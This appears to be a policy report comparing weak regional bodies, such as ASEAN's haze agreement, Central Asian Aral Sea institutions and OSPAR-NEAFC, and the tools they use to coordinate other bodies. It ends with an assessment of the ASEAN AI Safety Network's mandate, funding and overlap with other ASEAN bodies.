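Burning is a cheap way to clear land for plantations in Indonesia, and in dry years the fires spread into peat and send smoke over Singapore and Malaysia. A regional meteorological centre in Singapore has tracked the fires and issued warnings since 1993, so Southeast Asia's regional body can detect the harm almost as it happens.

All ten of ASEAN's then members signed the Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution on 10 June 2002. It needed six ratifications to enter into force, and ASEAN (2003) announced that it would do so on 25 November 2003, after Brunei, Malaysia, Myanmar, Singapore, Vietnam and Thailand had ratified. Indonesia, where most of the fires burned, did not ratify until 2014, almost eleven years after the agreement took effect.

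Ratification did not stop the fires either. Severe haze returned in 2015 and 2019, and ASEAN missed its goal of a haze-free region by 2020. In 2023 it adopted a new plan with a target of 2030. That year Indonesia's environment minister rejected Malaysian complaints about smoke, saying "We are working not based upon Malaysia's request," according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia says no transboundary haze to Malaysia*.

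The 2026 fires were Indonesia's most intense in 11 years, according to *Indonesia president conveys apology to Singapore, Malaysia over wildfire haze* (2026). By mid-November they had burned 2.88 million hectares, according to the monitoring group Nusantara Atlas, cited in Gulf News' *Indonesia apologises to Malaysia, Singapore over wildfire haze* (2026). Singapore had 18 consecutive days of unhealthy air in October. President Prabowo Subianto apologised to both neighbours at an ASEAN summit, but also said the haze was "not our fault". By then Indonesia had revoked 17 land concessions in connection with the fires.

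The agreement may have had some effect despite these dates. A strong El Niño, a Pacific weather pattern that brings drought to Indonesia, worsened the 2026 season, and the fires might have been larger without the agreement. Calculating a Helm and Sprinz score would require estimating how much land would have burned in each dry year without it. But the agreement has clearly not achieved its stated aim, and a lack of information does not explain the failure. "We have become much better at tracking fires than preventing them," Simon Tay, who chairs the Singapore Institute of International Affairs, said in The Straits Times' *Why has ASEAN struggled to tackle haze*.

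The agreement is legally binding, but it leaves enforcement to each government and gives ASEAN no penalties to impose. Members settle disputes by consultation. Outside help with firefighting requires the consent of the country where the fires are. The Singaporean minister told parliament that Singapore offered help on 16 October 2026 and that Indonesia replied three days later that it could manage, according to CNA's *Singapore to push for stronger action against haze as 2027 ASEAN chair*.

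Money is also scarce. The haze fund depends on voluntary contributions, and its initial target was $500,000. The World Bank put the damage from Indonesia's 2015 fires at $16.1 billion, about 32,000 times as much. *Jerebu masalah bersama, Asean ada jalan tanganinya* (Berita Harian, 2026), an opinion article co-written by a former ASEAN secretary-general, makes this comparison and argues that ASEAN has the law it needs but has not put it into practice.

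The coordinating centre is a good example of that delay. It is a key part of the 2002 agreement and would share firefighting expertise and manage requests for emergency aid. Its history since 2023 is as follows:

- September 2023: ASEAN leaders meet in Jakarta and inaugurate the centre, according to ANTARA's *ASEAN inaugurates ACC THPC to combat haze pollution* (2023).
- May 2025: member states sign the agreement to establish it, a date given in VietnamPlus' *ASEAN countries step up efforts to combat transboundary haze* (2026).
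- April 2026: Indonesia's environment minister opens the secretariat's office in Jakarta, as reported in RRI's *Indonesia Inaugurates ASEAN ACC THPC Secretariat, Fosters Cross-Border Control* (2026).
- November 2026: only Vietnam, Singapore and Malaysia have completed ratification, out of the six states the agreement needs, ASEAN's secretary-general says in CNA's *ASEAN chief highlights unusually extensive haze talks*.

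Slow ratification is common elsewhere (the African Union's Malabo Convention on cybersecurity took nine years to enter into force). But a centre that has opened twice still has no legal basis, so launches should not be counted as results.

Singapore has acted on its own through a 2014 law that lets it pursue companies responsible for haze even if the burning takes place abroad. After the 2015 fires, Singapore issued notices to six Indonesian companies, but the Indonesian government did not supply the information it requested, and a court warrant against a company director in 2016 led to a diplomatic dispute. In October 2026 Singapore issued notices to ten companies, and later that month the two governments announced a joint task force to investigate firms linked to the fires. Singapore can use its national law to threaten companies that have interests there, which ASEAN cannot do, but investigators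 still need evidence from Indonesia.

### Central Asia: many bodies, one missing convention

The Aral Sea, once among the largest inland seas in the world, shrank after Soviet planners diverted its two rivers to irrigate cotton. Since independence, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan have shared institutions under the International Fund for Saving the Aral Sea, which their presidents oversee.

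One commission under the fund deals with water and another with sustainable development, which includes the environment. The water side alone has several bodies, according to the founding texts collected by CAWater-Info. The water commission dates from 1992 and has a secretariat, an information centre with national branches and a centre for measurement. The Amu Darya and Syr Darya basins also have separate associations. Salt and pesticides in a river can concern both commissions, and neither can instruct the other.

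In November 2006 the governments had a chance to bring environmental cooperation under one legal agreement. *The Framework Convention for the Protection of the Environment* closely resembles the Mediterranean model. It provides for protocols on subjects such as air, water, waste and emergencies, and requires the parties to review regularly how the region's existing bodies work together. The conference was to take all its decisions unanimously and to set each state's contribution at its first meeting.

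Only Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan signed. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan said their ministries had not agreed to the text. Commentators in IWPR's *Environmental Deal Fails to Win Broad Support* suspected the two governments of avoiding liability for environmental damage. The downstream states thought upstream states should be responsible for the quality of the water they sent down. A Kyrgyz ecologist replied that Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan took the water for irrigation and should share the responsibility. The duty to restore degraded land could also have forced Uzbekistan to plant less cotton and Kazakhstan less wheat.

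This is some evidence against the view that vague general duties make a framework convention easy to sign. The Central Asian text was about as general as the Mediterranean one, but the two governments could already guess who would have to pay. The convention also came with no money. UNEP reported a renewed commitment to complete ratification at a later meeting in Ashgabat, so the process was still unfinished well after the signing.

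The older bodies have survived. The water commission held its 95th meeting on 7 October 2026, according to EC IFAS (2026), the fund's executive committee. Regular meetings may well help states avoid quarrels over water, but the number of meetings doesn't show whether they do. The fund was originally meant to save the Aral Sea, but its chairman, Askhat Orazbay, told Nuttall (2026) that the sea "unfortunately cannot be saved any more" (*Central Asian states adapt to irreversible Aral Sea disaster, official says*). The fund now concentrates on reducing the damage and improving the lives of people nearby.

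Reform is still under discussion. In April 2026 Uzbekistan's president proposed new financing, a wider mandate and performance indicators for the fund's main programme, according to IICA's *News of Cental Asia* (2026). He also asked Kyrgyzstan to resume full participation, according to Kun.uz's *Shavkat Mirziyoyev elected IFAS president for 2027–2029 as leaders sign Astana Declaration* (2026). Until it does, the fund lacks the full cooperation of an upstream state whose water the others need.

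### Active, dormant or dead

Many bodies keep meeting without solving their problem. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) used a new measure of vitality to classify international economic organisations from 1950 onwards. About 52% were alive and functioning, nearly 38% were "zombies", which carry on without being truly active, and about 10% were essentially dead.

Gray then tested what distinguished the groups and found that organisations were more likely to stay active if their secretariats could attract talented staff and make policy with some independence. Cause may also run the other way, since able people prefer to work for an organisation that is already active. In a later brief for the United Nations University, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past level. The brief uses four categories: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death.

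Her shares might not hold for environmental or AI bodies, because her sample consists of economic organisations. The death rate in particular depends on the sample. In *Death of international organizations*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of intergovernmental organisations of all kinds since 1815 had died. Still, if about 38% of the bodies in another field were zombies, the fact that a body had a secretariat would be weak evidence that the secretariat was doing its job.

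Vitality also differs from effectiveness, since an organisation must be active to have much effect but can be active for decades and have little. The Central Asian water commission looks healthy if judged by how often it meets, but a Helm and Sprinz score would measure how much water and land the five states saved that they would otherwise have lost.

### What explains the differences?

The four cases differ in several ways at once:

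| | Mediterranean | Baltic | ASEAN haze | Central Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Funding** | Dependable core budget, donors for the rest | National spending on treatment plants | Small voluntary fund | No money set aside for the 2006 convention |
| **Monitoring** | Shared programme, late national reports | Yearly loads for each sub-basin | Fire tracking since 1993 | Performance indicators proposed in 2026 |
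| **Source of the harm** | All coasts | All coasts, with large gaps in Poland and Lithuania | Mainly Indonesia | Upstream and downstream states blame each other |
| **Outside pressure** | EU law in 8 of 21 coastal states | EU law in 8 of 9 coastal states | Singapore's law on foreign polluters | UN and donor support |
| **Result** | Policy changed, effect on pollution disputed | Phosphorus down 33%, nitrogen down 11% | Severe fires in 2015, 2019 and 2026 | Aral Sea beyond full restoration |

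Four cases are too few to show how much each of at least four possible causes contributed. The Baltic has the best measured results, but it also has rich members, detailed monitoring and EU law. Any of these could be the main reason, or all of them together. The evidence on funding is especially weak because the countries that pay reliably also tend to have capable ministries and voters who care about the environment.

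Some narrower conclusions are safer, because a single counterexample can refute a general claim. Southeast Asia has had good monitoring for over thirty years and still has severe fires, so monitoring alone is not enough. A binding treaty is not enough either, even when the main source of the harm has ratified it, since Indonesia's fires of 2015, 2019 and 2026 all came after Indonesia ratified. EU law also seems insufficient, since seven of the eight EU members on the Baltic are likely to miss their 2030 nutrient targets. Nor is it necessary for every large reduction, since St Petersburg made its large cut in phosphorus outside the EU.

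Comparing sewage with farming in the Baltic is more informative than comparing regions, because the same governments worked on both under the same commission. They did much better on sewage, where a city could build a treatment plant, than on farming, where they had to change the habits of many private businesses. The haze fits this pattern, since the Indonesian authorities would have to police plantation companies and farmers over a vast area, though two regions are limited evidence.

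The position of the state that causes the harm also seems to matter, although the evidence is mixed. Indonesia stayed outside the haze agreement for over a decade, and Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan stayed out of a convention that might have reduced their cotton and wheat harvests. But all three suffer badly from the harm themselves, so being able to export pollution doesn't fully explain why they stayed out. The people who profit from burning or irrigation are often not those who breathe the smoke or live beside the dry seabed, and a regional secretariat has no say over how a government weighs one group against the other.

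Frontier AI is likely to be harder in this respect, because the companies that build the most capable models are mainly in the United States and China. Neither country belongs to any of the weak regional bodies that might want to restrain those companies, whereas Indonesia takes part in ASEAN's discussions of smoke.

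## How can a body that cannot give orders coordinate other bodies?

Weak bodies have found several ways to coordinate offices they cannot command. They can support an organisation that already shares their aims, make an agreement with another body, name one body to lead on each task, or have governments review one another's policies. Their staff can also influence decisions that only governments have the right to take.

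### Orchestration

A body that lacks the power or money for a task can look for someone else who wants to do it. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) calls this orchestration. An orchestrator, such as a regional secretariat, enlists an intermediary, such as a charity or a professional association, to pursue a shared goal. The intermediary takes part voluntarily and can leave.

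*Orchestration*, a chapter by the same four political scientists, sets it against three other ways of governing:

| | With power to compel | Without power to compel |
|---|---|---|
| **Directly** | Hierarchy: the body gives orders to those it wants to influence | Collaboration: the body works with them |
| **Through someone else** | Delegation: the body appoints an agent it can control | Orchestration: the body supports a willing intermediary |

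The orchestrator first looks for an organisation with similar aims to act as its intermediary. It then supports that organisation with money, staff or data, or with guidance, formal approval and public endorsement. It can attach conditions to this support, which gives it some influence over what the intermediary does.

Delegation and orchestration tend to fail in different ways. A city that contracts out its water supply can choose the most capable firm and enforce the contract, so the main risk is that the firm neglects the pipes. An orchestrator has no such control over its partner, so it has to choose one that shares its aims, and that partner may not be able to do the job. In Kosovo after the war, foreign donors found local groups that were eager to promote reconciliation. But people on every side despised these groups because they had members from several ethnic communities and refused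 to take sides. The donors could have made them more popular only by encouraging them to take sides, which would have undermined reconciliation.

The World Health Organization (WHO) had more success with reports of disease. Some governments wanted to remain the only source of news about their own outbreaks. The WHO could not overrule them, but the internet allowed it to support new networks that spread this information. The networks had already proved useful against the SARS epidemic of 2003 by the time governments became aware of them, and the governments approved them. In 2005, the WHO's members adopted rules that let it consider unofficial reports and ask the government concerned to verify them.

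Abbott and colleagues expect international organisations to use orchestration when they have narrow mandates, small budgets and many members with a veto. Delegation often needs formal approval, whereas an orchestrator can start quietly, as the WHO did. The orchestrator needs possible partners and a way to tell which of them share its aims. Orchestration works well for tasks that depend on expertise or independence, but poorly for dangerous or costly ones, because volunteers have little reason to bear large losses for someone else. A government that cares enough about the result will usually pay for firmer control.

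An intermediary may also lose interest and make only token efforts, or it may outgrow its sponsor. European governments helped their banks grow into national champions in the 1990s, and many of the largest later lobbied to move banking supervision from the national to the European level. Accountability is also a problem because voters cannot remove an intermediary that their government does not control.

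Abbott and colleagues argue that where delegation is not possible, a scheme should be compared with no governance at all, so even a fairly ineffective one may be the best available. That standard seems too generous, because a scheme that does little can still let ministers claim that they have dealt with the problem, which makes a stronger scheme less likely.

### Agreements between bodies

Two organisations can also agree directly to share information and take account of each other's work. In the North-East Atlantic, OSPAR (the name comes from conventions signed in Oslo and Paris) protects the marine environment, while the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC) manages fishing. Both can make binding rules, so neither is weak in its own field, but neither has any authority over the other. NEAFC and OSPAR's *Protecting the Marine Environment of the North-East Atlantic* sets out their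 powers on the high seas:

| | OSPAR | NEAFC |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 15 governments and the EU | Denmark (for the Faroe Islands and Greenland), the EU, Iceland, Norway, Russia and the United Kingdom |
| **May regulate** | Research, cable-laying, dumping, artificial islands and other installations, deep-sea tourism | Fishing, except for tuna and other highly migratory species |
| **Binding instruments** | Decisions | Recommendations on fishing |
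| **How it checks** | Yearly reports from governments | Vessel tracking, catch reports, inspections at sea and in port |

OSPAR can declare a protected area but cannot keep trawlers out of it. NEAFC can ban the trawlers, but it has no power to stop a company from laying a cable. The two bodies also mean different things by "recommendation", since NEAFC's can bind its members and OSPAR's cannot.

The two secretariats began with informal contacts, signed a memorandum of understanding in 2008 and adopted a wider Collective Arrangement in 2014. The International Seabed Authority's *Collective arrangement between competent international organizations on cooperation and coordination* (2014) reproduces the text. It covers a shared list of areas in which either body has restricted some activity, and it asks the organisations to:

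- pass on new scientific findings and monitoring data
- tell each other about existing and planned human activities in the listed areas
- cooperate on environmental impact assessments
- consult every year on their aims and measures
- exchange data and collect it in standard formats
- consult the coastal state where the seabed below an area belongs to it

Each item is something the organisations "should" do, often only "where appropriate". Each body approves only its own entries on the list, so a disagreement about one area need not hold up the rest.

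Conditions favoured the arrangement. Most OSPAR countries also take part in NEAFC, either directly or through the EU. The two bodies covered the same waters and took advice from the same scientific organisation, the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea. In 2018 they agreed to ask it jointly for advice on deep-sea sharks, rays and chimaeras, according to OSPAR's *North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission*. OSPAR's *Collective Arrangement* adds that the process improved coordination inside the ministries of shared members, although OSPAR is judging its own work. The two bodies may not continue to cover the same waters, because OSPAR's *Conservation and Sustainable Use of Marine Biological Diversity* (2026) reports an agreement to extend OSPAR's area around the islands of Macaronesia.

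It is hard to say how much the arrangement has added to the protection of the sea, because NEAFC has protected it with its own binding rules and inspections. NEAFC began closing areas to protect corals and sponges in 2005, three years before the memorandum. It allows commercial bottom fishing in only about 2% of the high seas it regulates, and it counts 14 confirmed breaches of its bottom-fishing rules in ten years.

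A global accounting rule also discourages useful overlap. Governments have promised to protect 30% of the sea by 2030, and a fishing closure can count towards this target only if it lies outside existing protected areas. NEAFC's closures cover 7% of the high seas in the region, but it can report only 2% because the other 5% overlaps with OSPAR's protected areas. NEAFC cannot count the overlap even where OSPAR protects only the water and NEAFC protects the seabed beneath it, although the two measures together protect more than either alone.

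### Why other bodies stayed out

OSPAR and NEAFC intended the arrangement to include every organisation with powers in the region. The two most important organisations that have not joined are the International Maritime Organization, which regulates shipping, and the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the seabed beyond national waters. Both have attended meetings.

Germany and Britain proposed in 2014 that the Authority's secretariat should join the arrangement, but the member governments on the Authority's Council disagreed and took no decision (International Seabed Authority, 2015). At the first meeting under the arrangement, the secretariat said that the organisers needed to show what joining would add to its 2010 memorandum with OSPAR. France and Norway took a similar proposal to the shipping organisation's environment committee, which ran out of time to discuss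 it. The committee later advised them to submit it to the organisation's Council, according to that Council's *Summary of Decisions* (2015).

The International Seabed Authority (2024) attributes both bodies' reluctance partly to some members' concerns about regional organisations' role in managing the high seas. These concerns are understandable, because a state outside the region has a vote in the global bodies but none in OSPAR. If the global bodies began to follow OSPAR's list of protected areas, that state would lose influence without its consent.

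OSPAR gave such states more reason to worry in June 2023, when it extended one of its protected areas from the water down to the seabed. The site covers 546,511 square kilometres, about the size of mainland France. The Authority had sent comments earlier that month, but OSPAR treated them as late and left them out of the final scientific case for the site. OSPAR had also not attended the Authority's workshops on a plan for part of the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. The Authority's Secretary-General argued that the decision appeared to conflict with the Authority's exclusive power over mining, and that it might not work because it bound only OSPAR's 16 members.

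No one was mining in the area, and the Authority considered valuable deposits there unlikely, so the dispute was mainly about who had the right to decide. The 2010 memorandum had given each body a seat at the other's meetings but included no specific procedure for consulting on such a decision. In November 2023 the two secretariats agreed to meet more often. That may prevent another late letter, but it does not settle which body has authority over the seabed.

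The High Seas Treaty, which OSPAR (2026) welcomed when it took effect in January 2026, may change the setting by letting a global conference of the parties create protected areas. States from outside the region, which could not take part in OSPAR's decisions, can take part in the conference's.

### A lead body for each task

Organisations that share information still have to decide who should act. They can list the tasks that need doing and name one body to lead on each. The lead calls the others together, asks who is doing what and looks for needs that nobody is meeting. The others keep their own budgets and managers, so the lead can coordinate them only if they accept its role. It also needs money for the extra work, and the group needs a rule for tasks that no one takes on.

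Humanitarian agencies adopted this approach in 2005, after a review found that no agency was clearly responsible for some needs in emergencies. A committee of UN agencies and other aid organisations divided relief work into "clusters" and named leads for them. The WHO took health, the UN children's agency UNICEF took water and sanitation, and the World Food Programme took logistics. If no one fills a critical gap, the lead agency, as "provider of last resort", should try to fill it as long as it has funding and safe access.

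Steets, Grünewald and colleagues studied the cluster system in six countries for the *Cluster Approach Evaluation 2 Synthesis Report* (2010). They found that it had helped agencies cover more needs and identify gaps and duplication, but that clusters largely excluded national and local organisations and many cluster meetings focused on process rather than action. The evaluators could not observe the same emergencies without clusters, so their evidence that clusters helped is weaker than their evidence about who took part.

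A lead agency can fail by favouring its own programmes when it advises donors where money should go. It can also lack the funds to act as "provider of last resort", even though the phrase implies a guarantee. A written division of tasks should therefore state who will pay if the lead has to step in.

### Peer review

The EU has used peer review in fields where its members did not want to give it more power, including employment, pensions and poverty. EU leaders named the procedure the open method of coordination at their Lisbon summit in March 2000. Governments first agree on common guidelines and indicators of progress. Each then writes a national plan with its own targets. The European Commission and the other governments compare the results, question one another and repeat the exercise. A government that does badly may receive a recommendation but is not fined.

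The method can work through embarrassment, since few ministers want to come last in a published table. It can also work through learning, if officials find that a neighbour has solved a problem they share. Both require comparable statistics and frank reviewers. Embarrassment also requires publicity, because a low ranking does little harm to a minister if no newspaper or opposition party notices it.

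The leaders at Lisbon wanted about 70% of working-age people to be in employment by 2010, but only about 64% were. The rate had peaked at about 66% in 2008, before the financial crisis reduced it. *Facing the Challenge* (2004), a report by a group under the former Dutch prime minister Wim Kok, had already concluded that the method had fallen far short of expectations.

Research on national policy gives a more favourable picture. Zeitlin and Pochet's *The Open Method of Co-ordination in Action* (2005) and Heidenreich and Zeitlin's *Changing European Employment and Welfare Regimes* (2009) found that the method had moved subjects such as childcare and lifelong learning up national agendas. It had also led ministries to work together more and improve their statistics. Direct effects on legislation were harder to show, because governments had often helped to write the guidelines and could present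 existing plans as a response to them. In a chapter of the 2005 book, Jelle Visser called the method a "selective amplifier" of national reform strategies. Ministers cited the recommendations that supported what they already wanted and paid less attention to the others.

The EU was also unusually well suited to this procedure because it had a large professional staff to write the comparisons and a statistical office to supply the figures. A regional body with only a few officials and national reports that arrive late would probably get less from it.

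### How secretariats gain influence

All these tools give a secretariat work, and that work can bring it influence. Secretariat staff may follow a subject for decades, while government delegates may handle it for two or three years among many other duties. Staff know which proposals failed before and why, and they decide which findings to put in a ten-page summary. When staff write the first draft of a decision, delegates usually argue about changes to that text instead of starting again. Staff who prepare the agenda can put a subject before ministers when agreement is most likely, or schedule it for the end of a long day.

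NEAFC's secretariat influences governments through information. It analyses ships' movements and catch reports to identify vessels that may have fished on the bottom outside the permitted areas. It then alerts the government responsible for the vessel and reports the case to NEAFC's annual meeting. The secretariat cannot punish the captain, but the government has to investigate, knowing that the other members have heard about the case.

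Biermann and Siebenhüner's *Managers of Global Change* (2009) compared how nine international environmental offices influenced what people know, the rules that governments negotiate, and governments' ability to carry out those rules. Their influence varied widely. The climate secretariat had little independent influence, largely because cutting emissions was costly and governments tightly limited its mandate. Offices with similar formal powers also differed in influence, which the book attributes partly to their staff, leadership and working methods.

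In *Exploring the hidden influence of international treaty secretariats*, Jörgens, Kolleck and Saerbeck (2016) mapped who communicated with whom on Twitter about a UN work programme on gender and climate change. They found the climate secretariat in a central position, which lets its staff pass information and ideas between groups that might not otherwise talk. This does not prove that the staff changed any government's decision, and a Twitter debate about gender may differ greatly from a closed negotiation about money.

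Member states can limit this influence by cutting the budget, appointing a cautious chief or requiring approval for each new task. The seabed authority's secretariat could not join the Collective Arrangement because the authority's Council failed to agree. Governments also guard against informal routes. In 2015, after a member asked for confirmation of the rules, the shipping organisation's Council repeated that informal groups could not take decisions for the organisation's official bodies. A secretariat therefore has the most freedom on subjects that governments find useful but not very important. The WHO's outbreak networks were an exception, because governments cared a great deal about outbreaks but noticed the networks late.

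### Does soft coordination work only where states already agree?

The main objection to these tools is that they work only where states already agree, and so add little to what would have happened anyway. Experience in the North-East Atlantic partly supports this. OSPAR and NEAFC cooperate well because many of the same governments belong to both, and the arrangement stopped expanding when it reached organisations whose members disagreed.

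But states that agree do not automatically cooperate. OSPAR and NEAFC shared most of their members for years before they had a joint list of protected areas. Someone had to propose a format and call the meetings. Similarly, both institutes in the format game want a common template and can still fail to adopt one.

Governments are also seldom united. The open method of coordination gave an employment minister an argument to use against a finance minister at home. If the employment minister would otherwise have lost, the method changed the policy, even though it only supported what part of the government already wanted.

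The outbreak networks are the clearest evidence against the objection, because some states had opposed sharing the information. The WHO succeeded because it could get the information from doctors and journalists, who could report an outbreak without their government's permission. By contrast, OSPAR has no other way to get the power to grant or refuse mining contracts, and ASEAN has no other way to put out fires in Indonesia. Disagreement is therefore much less of an obstacle when a weak body needs information that several people hold than when it needs an action that only one government can take.

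### A map of tasks

A secretariat needs to know what is missing before it chooses a tool, and it can find out by asking who has the legal power, money and knowledge for each task. Suppose a region has a small secretariat and a development bank, and its largest state has an AI institute, a cybersecurity agency and a health regulator. In the table, P means that a body has the legal power for the task, M that it has the money, and K that it has the knowledge.

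| | Test new models for help with cyber attacks | Check chatbots that give medical advice | Make companies report AI incidents | Train officials in the smaller states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI institute** | P M K | K | K | K |
| **Cybersecurity agency** | P M K | – | M K | – |
| **Health regulator** | – | P | – | – |
| **Regional secretariat** | – | – | K | P |
| **Development bank** | – | – | – | M |
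| **All five together** | P M K (twice) | P K | M K | P M K |

A task can be done only if its column has all three letters. The cyber tests are duplicated, because the institute and the agency can each run them alone. They could agree that one will run the tests and the other will check a sample of the results. They might also keep both sets of tests if missing a danger would do great harm. Two Ps in one column also mean that the bodies could conflict, since both could give instructions to the same developer.

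The regulator has the power to check the medical chatbots and the institute knows how, but neither has money for the work, and the bank has set its money aside for training. An agreement between the regulator and the institute would therefore fail. The secretariat would do better to help them write a funding request first.

None of the bodies can make a company report incidents, although the area looks well covered because three of them understand it and one has a budget. The three might even create separate voluntary forms, which would duplicate work for companies and still leave reporting optional. The secretariat can persuade them to use a single form, but only governments can make reporting compulsory.

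Three bodies in the region could provide the training together, but none could do it alone. The secretariat has permission to run courses, the bank can pay for them and the institute can teach them, but each may assume that the training is someone else's job. This is the best opportunity for orchestration, because the secretariat only has to bring together two partners that lose little by helping.

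The letters don't show differences in degree. A K may stand for a team of forty or for one engineer who is about to resign. Bodies also have a reason to exaggerate, because they can lose part of their budget over an empty cell. The secretariat should ask each body when it last did the task, who did the work and who paid. It should not count a regulator as covering a task if the regulator has held the power for ten years and never used it.

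## What is the ASEAN AI Safety Network, and what can it do?

Southeast Asia has most of the offices in that map of tasks: an AI institute in Singapore, cybersecurity agencies, sector regulators and a regional secretariat that cannot command any of them. On 26 October 2025, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration in Kuala Lumpur to set up the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE), a body that would connect their countries' work on AI. The declaration's opening refers to unlocking AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025). It is a political statement, so no parliament had to ratify it, and a member that ignores it breaks no treaty.

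### What the leaders agreed

The network is voluntary and non-binding, according to *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, a summary from CADE, a project on civil society and digital policy. Its functions are to share knowledge, coordinate research, bring different disciplines together and help members develop national and regional safeguards. The problems that prompted it include misinformation, fraud, cross-border harm and members' uneven technical capacity. Most of these come from AI systems already in wide use, whereas much of the British and American institutes' work is on how people could misuse frontier models.

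The leaders gave the network the job of supporting two existing groups, not of running AI policy. These are the ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting, which brings together senior officials from the members' digital ministries, and the Working Group on AI Governance, which sits under it. In the chair's statement from the same summit, ASEAN (2025) acknowledged these two as the central coordinating and advisory bodies on AI governance. The network is therefore more like a research office for the two groups than a coordinating body.

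The US-ASEAN Business Council described a plan for a secretariat in Malaysia to run the network and a Governing Council of ASEAN senior officials to set its strategic direction. The digital ministers had not yet considered the details, so the final arrangement may differ. If the Governing Council consists of the same digital officials whom the network advises, they would be supervising their own adviser. They would readily hear the network's advice, but the network would find it hard to publish anything that embarrassed a member state.

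The declaration left the network's funding undecided. CADE reports that digital ministers had to define how the network would operate and find a "sustainable funding model". Malaysia, as the lead proponent, had to bring them a formal proposal. Leaving out the budget made the declaration easier to adopt, because no finance ministry had to agree to pay anything, but it postponed the hardest negotiation until after the leaders had announced the network.

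The declaration also names civil society, universities and companies as partners. This status gives a charity no vote or right to see documents, so its influence will depend on whether the secretariat invites it. Companies will probably find it easier to take part, since they can pay for staff and travel and they hold much of the information the network needs.

### From a feasibility study to a launch date

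The idea moved quickly at first, and then more slowly:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Digital ministers, meeting in Bangkok, endorse the project |
| During 2025 | Malaysia's digital ministry leads a feasibility study and consults the other members |
| August 2025 | ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, looks forward to formal establishment by early 2026 |
| October 2025 | The leaders adopt the declaration |
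| January 2026 | Digital ministers, meeting in Hanoi, endorse the declaration, and Malaysia announces that the secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur |
| July 2026 | Kao says that formal establishment will come "within this year" |

The early steps appear in *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a press release from MyDIGITAL, the government agency that hosts the centre behind the feasibility study. Kao's first estimate comes from Malay Mail's *Asean set to adopt AI safety network at 47th summit in 2026* (2025).

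In January 2026 the ministers endorsed the declaration that the leaders had already adopted, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). That settled where the secretariat would be, but it did not amount to agreeing a budget. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, still described the network in the future tense, saying it "will serve as a regional platform" for training, regulatory preparedness and safeguards, in Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026).

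Six months later, Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, called it the world's first regionally endorsed AI safety network and gave the new date. A delay of a few months is minor for an international body. But the haze centre opened twice without a legal basis, so it would be unwise to assume the network is working just because ASEAN has endorsed it twice.

At the Manila summit in November 2026, Japan and ASEAN launched a partnership to address threats from AI in the region, according to HeadTopics' *ASEAN adopts online scam principles, DEFA signed*. The partnership built on the *ASEAN–Japan Digital Ministers' Joint Statement* (2026) on safe and trustworthy AI, which the ministers had issued in January. Japan could become an important source of money and expertise for the network, but the partnership does not by itself set up the network.

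Better signs of a working network would be an agreement with Malaysia on the secretariat's legal status, an approved budget, a director with staff, and a first test or report. Legal status affects whom the secretariat answers to and what it can do. An office within a Malaysian ministry can hire quickly, but its staff answer to the Malaysian government. An office with international status could sign contracts and accept foreign money in its own name, and a developer might be more willing to give it confidential information.

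### Who else in ASEAN works on AI?

ASEAN had been issuing guidance on AI for more than a year before the leaders adopted the declaration. It adopted its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024, according to Kao (2025), in *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, and he described it as a baseline standard. In 2025 it approved an expanded guide on generative AI and a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030. The guides contain advice and the roadmap offers members practical tools, but none of these documents requires governments to pass laws or companies to run tests.

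Other parts of ASEAN have their own programmes:

| Body or project | Who is behind it | Work that touches on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Working Group on AI Governance | Senior digital officials | Coordinates and advises on AI governance |
| AI Safety Network | Digital ministers, with Malaysia as host | Supports the working group, research and training |
| AI tracks of the science committee | Science ministers | Training and a paper on generative AI |
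| Regional Computer Emergency Response Team | Members' cybersecurity officials | Shares information about cyber threats |
| Two regional cybersecurity centres | ASEAN with Japan, and ASEAN with Singapore | Train officials |
| Common approach for banks | National banking associations | A regional baseline for AI governance in banking |
| AI hub for small firms | Proposed by the Philippines | Helps small businesses use AI |

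ASEAN's digital and science ministers began working on generative AI at about the same time. In the *AMMSTI Statement on AI* (2024), the science ministers launched their committee's AI tracks for 2024 and 2025 and took note of a discussion paper on the responsible use of generative AI. They also noted that the digital officials had set up a working group on AI governance, which would deal with generative AI too. This showed that the science ministers knew about the group, but it did not decide whether the science or digital side should write the guidance.

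The cybersecurity bodies have a head start in sharing information. ASEAN launched the regional response team in Singapore in October 2024, and a year later it reported progress on the team's system for sharing good practice and information about threats. A company that suffers an AI-assisted attack could reasonably report it to its national cybersecurity agency, which would pass the report to this team. If the AI Safety Network also collected reports of such attacks, officials would have to report each attack twice or leave one body with an incomplete record.

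Banks are developing their own common approach. The ASEAN Banking Council, which brings together the national banking associations, met in Makati City on 13 and 14 November 2026 and endorsed the next phase of a project on a regional baseline for AI governance, according to Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework* (2026). This phase will produce a roadmap that lists the work, its order and who is responsible for it. The associations also agreed to share practices for managing risks from AI used by banks or their customers, and to hold workshops on digital fraud twice a year instead of once.

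The banks want their roadmap to match the work of the Working Group on AI Governance, and this should reduce the risk of contradictory advice. They are motivated mainly by differences in national rules, which make it harder to use one AI system in several countries. So, as in the format game, they have a reason to do the work without being ordered to. But a baseline that suits banks may not suit their customers. A bank gains from a single rule on when a chatbot may refuse a loan, even if the rule is too lax, so financial supervisors should welcome the coordination but also check the content of the rules.

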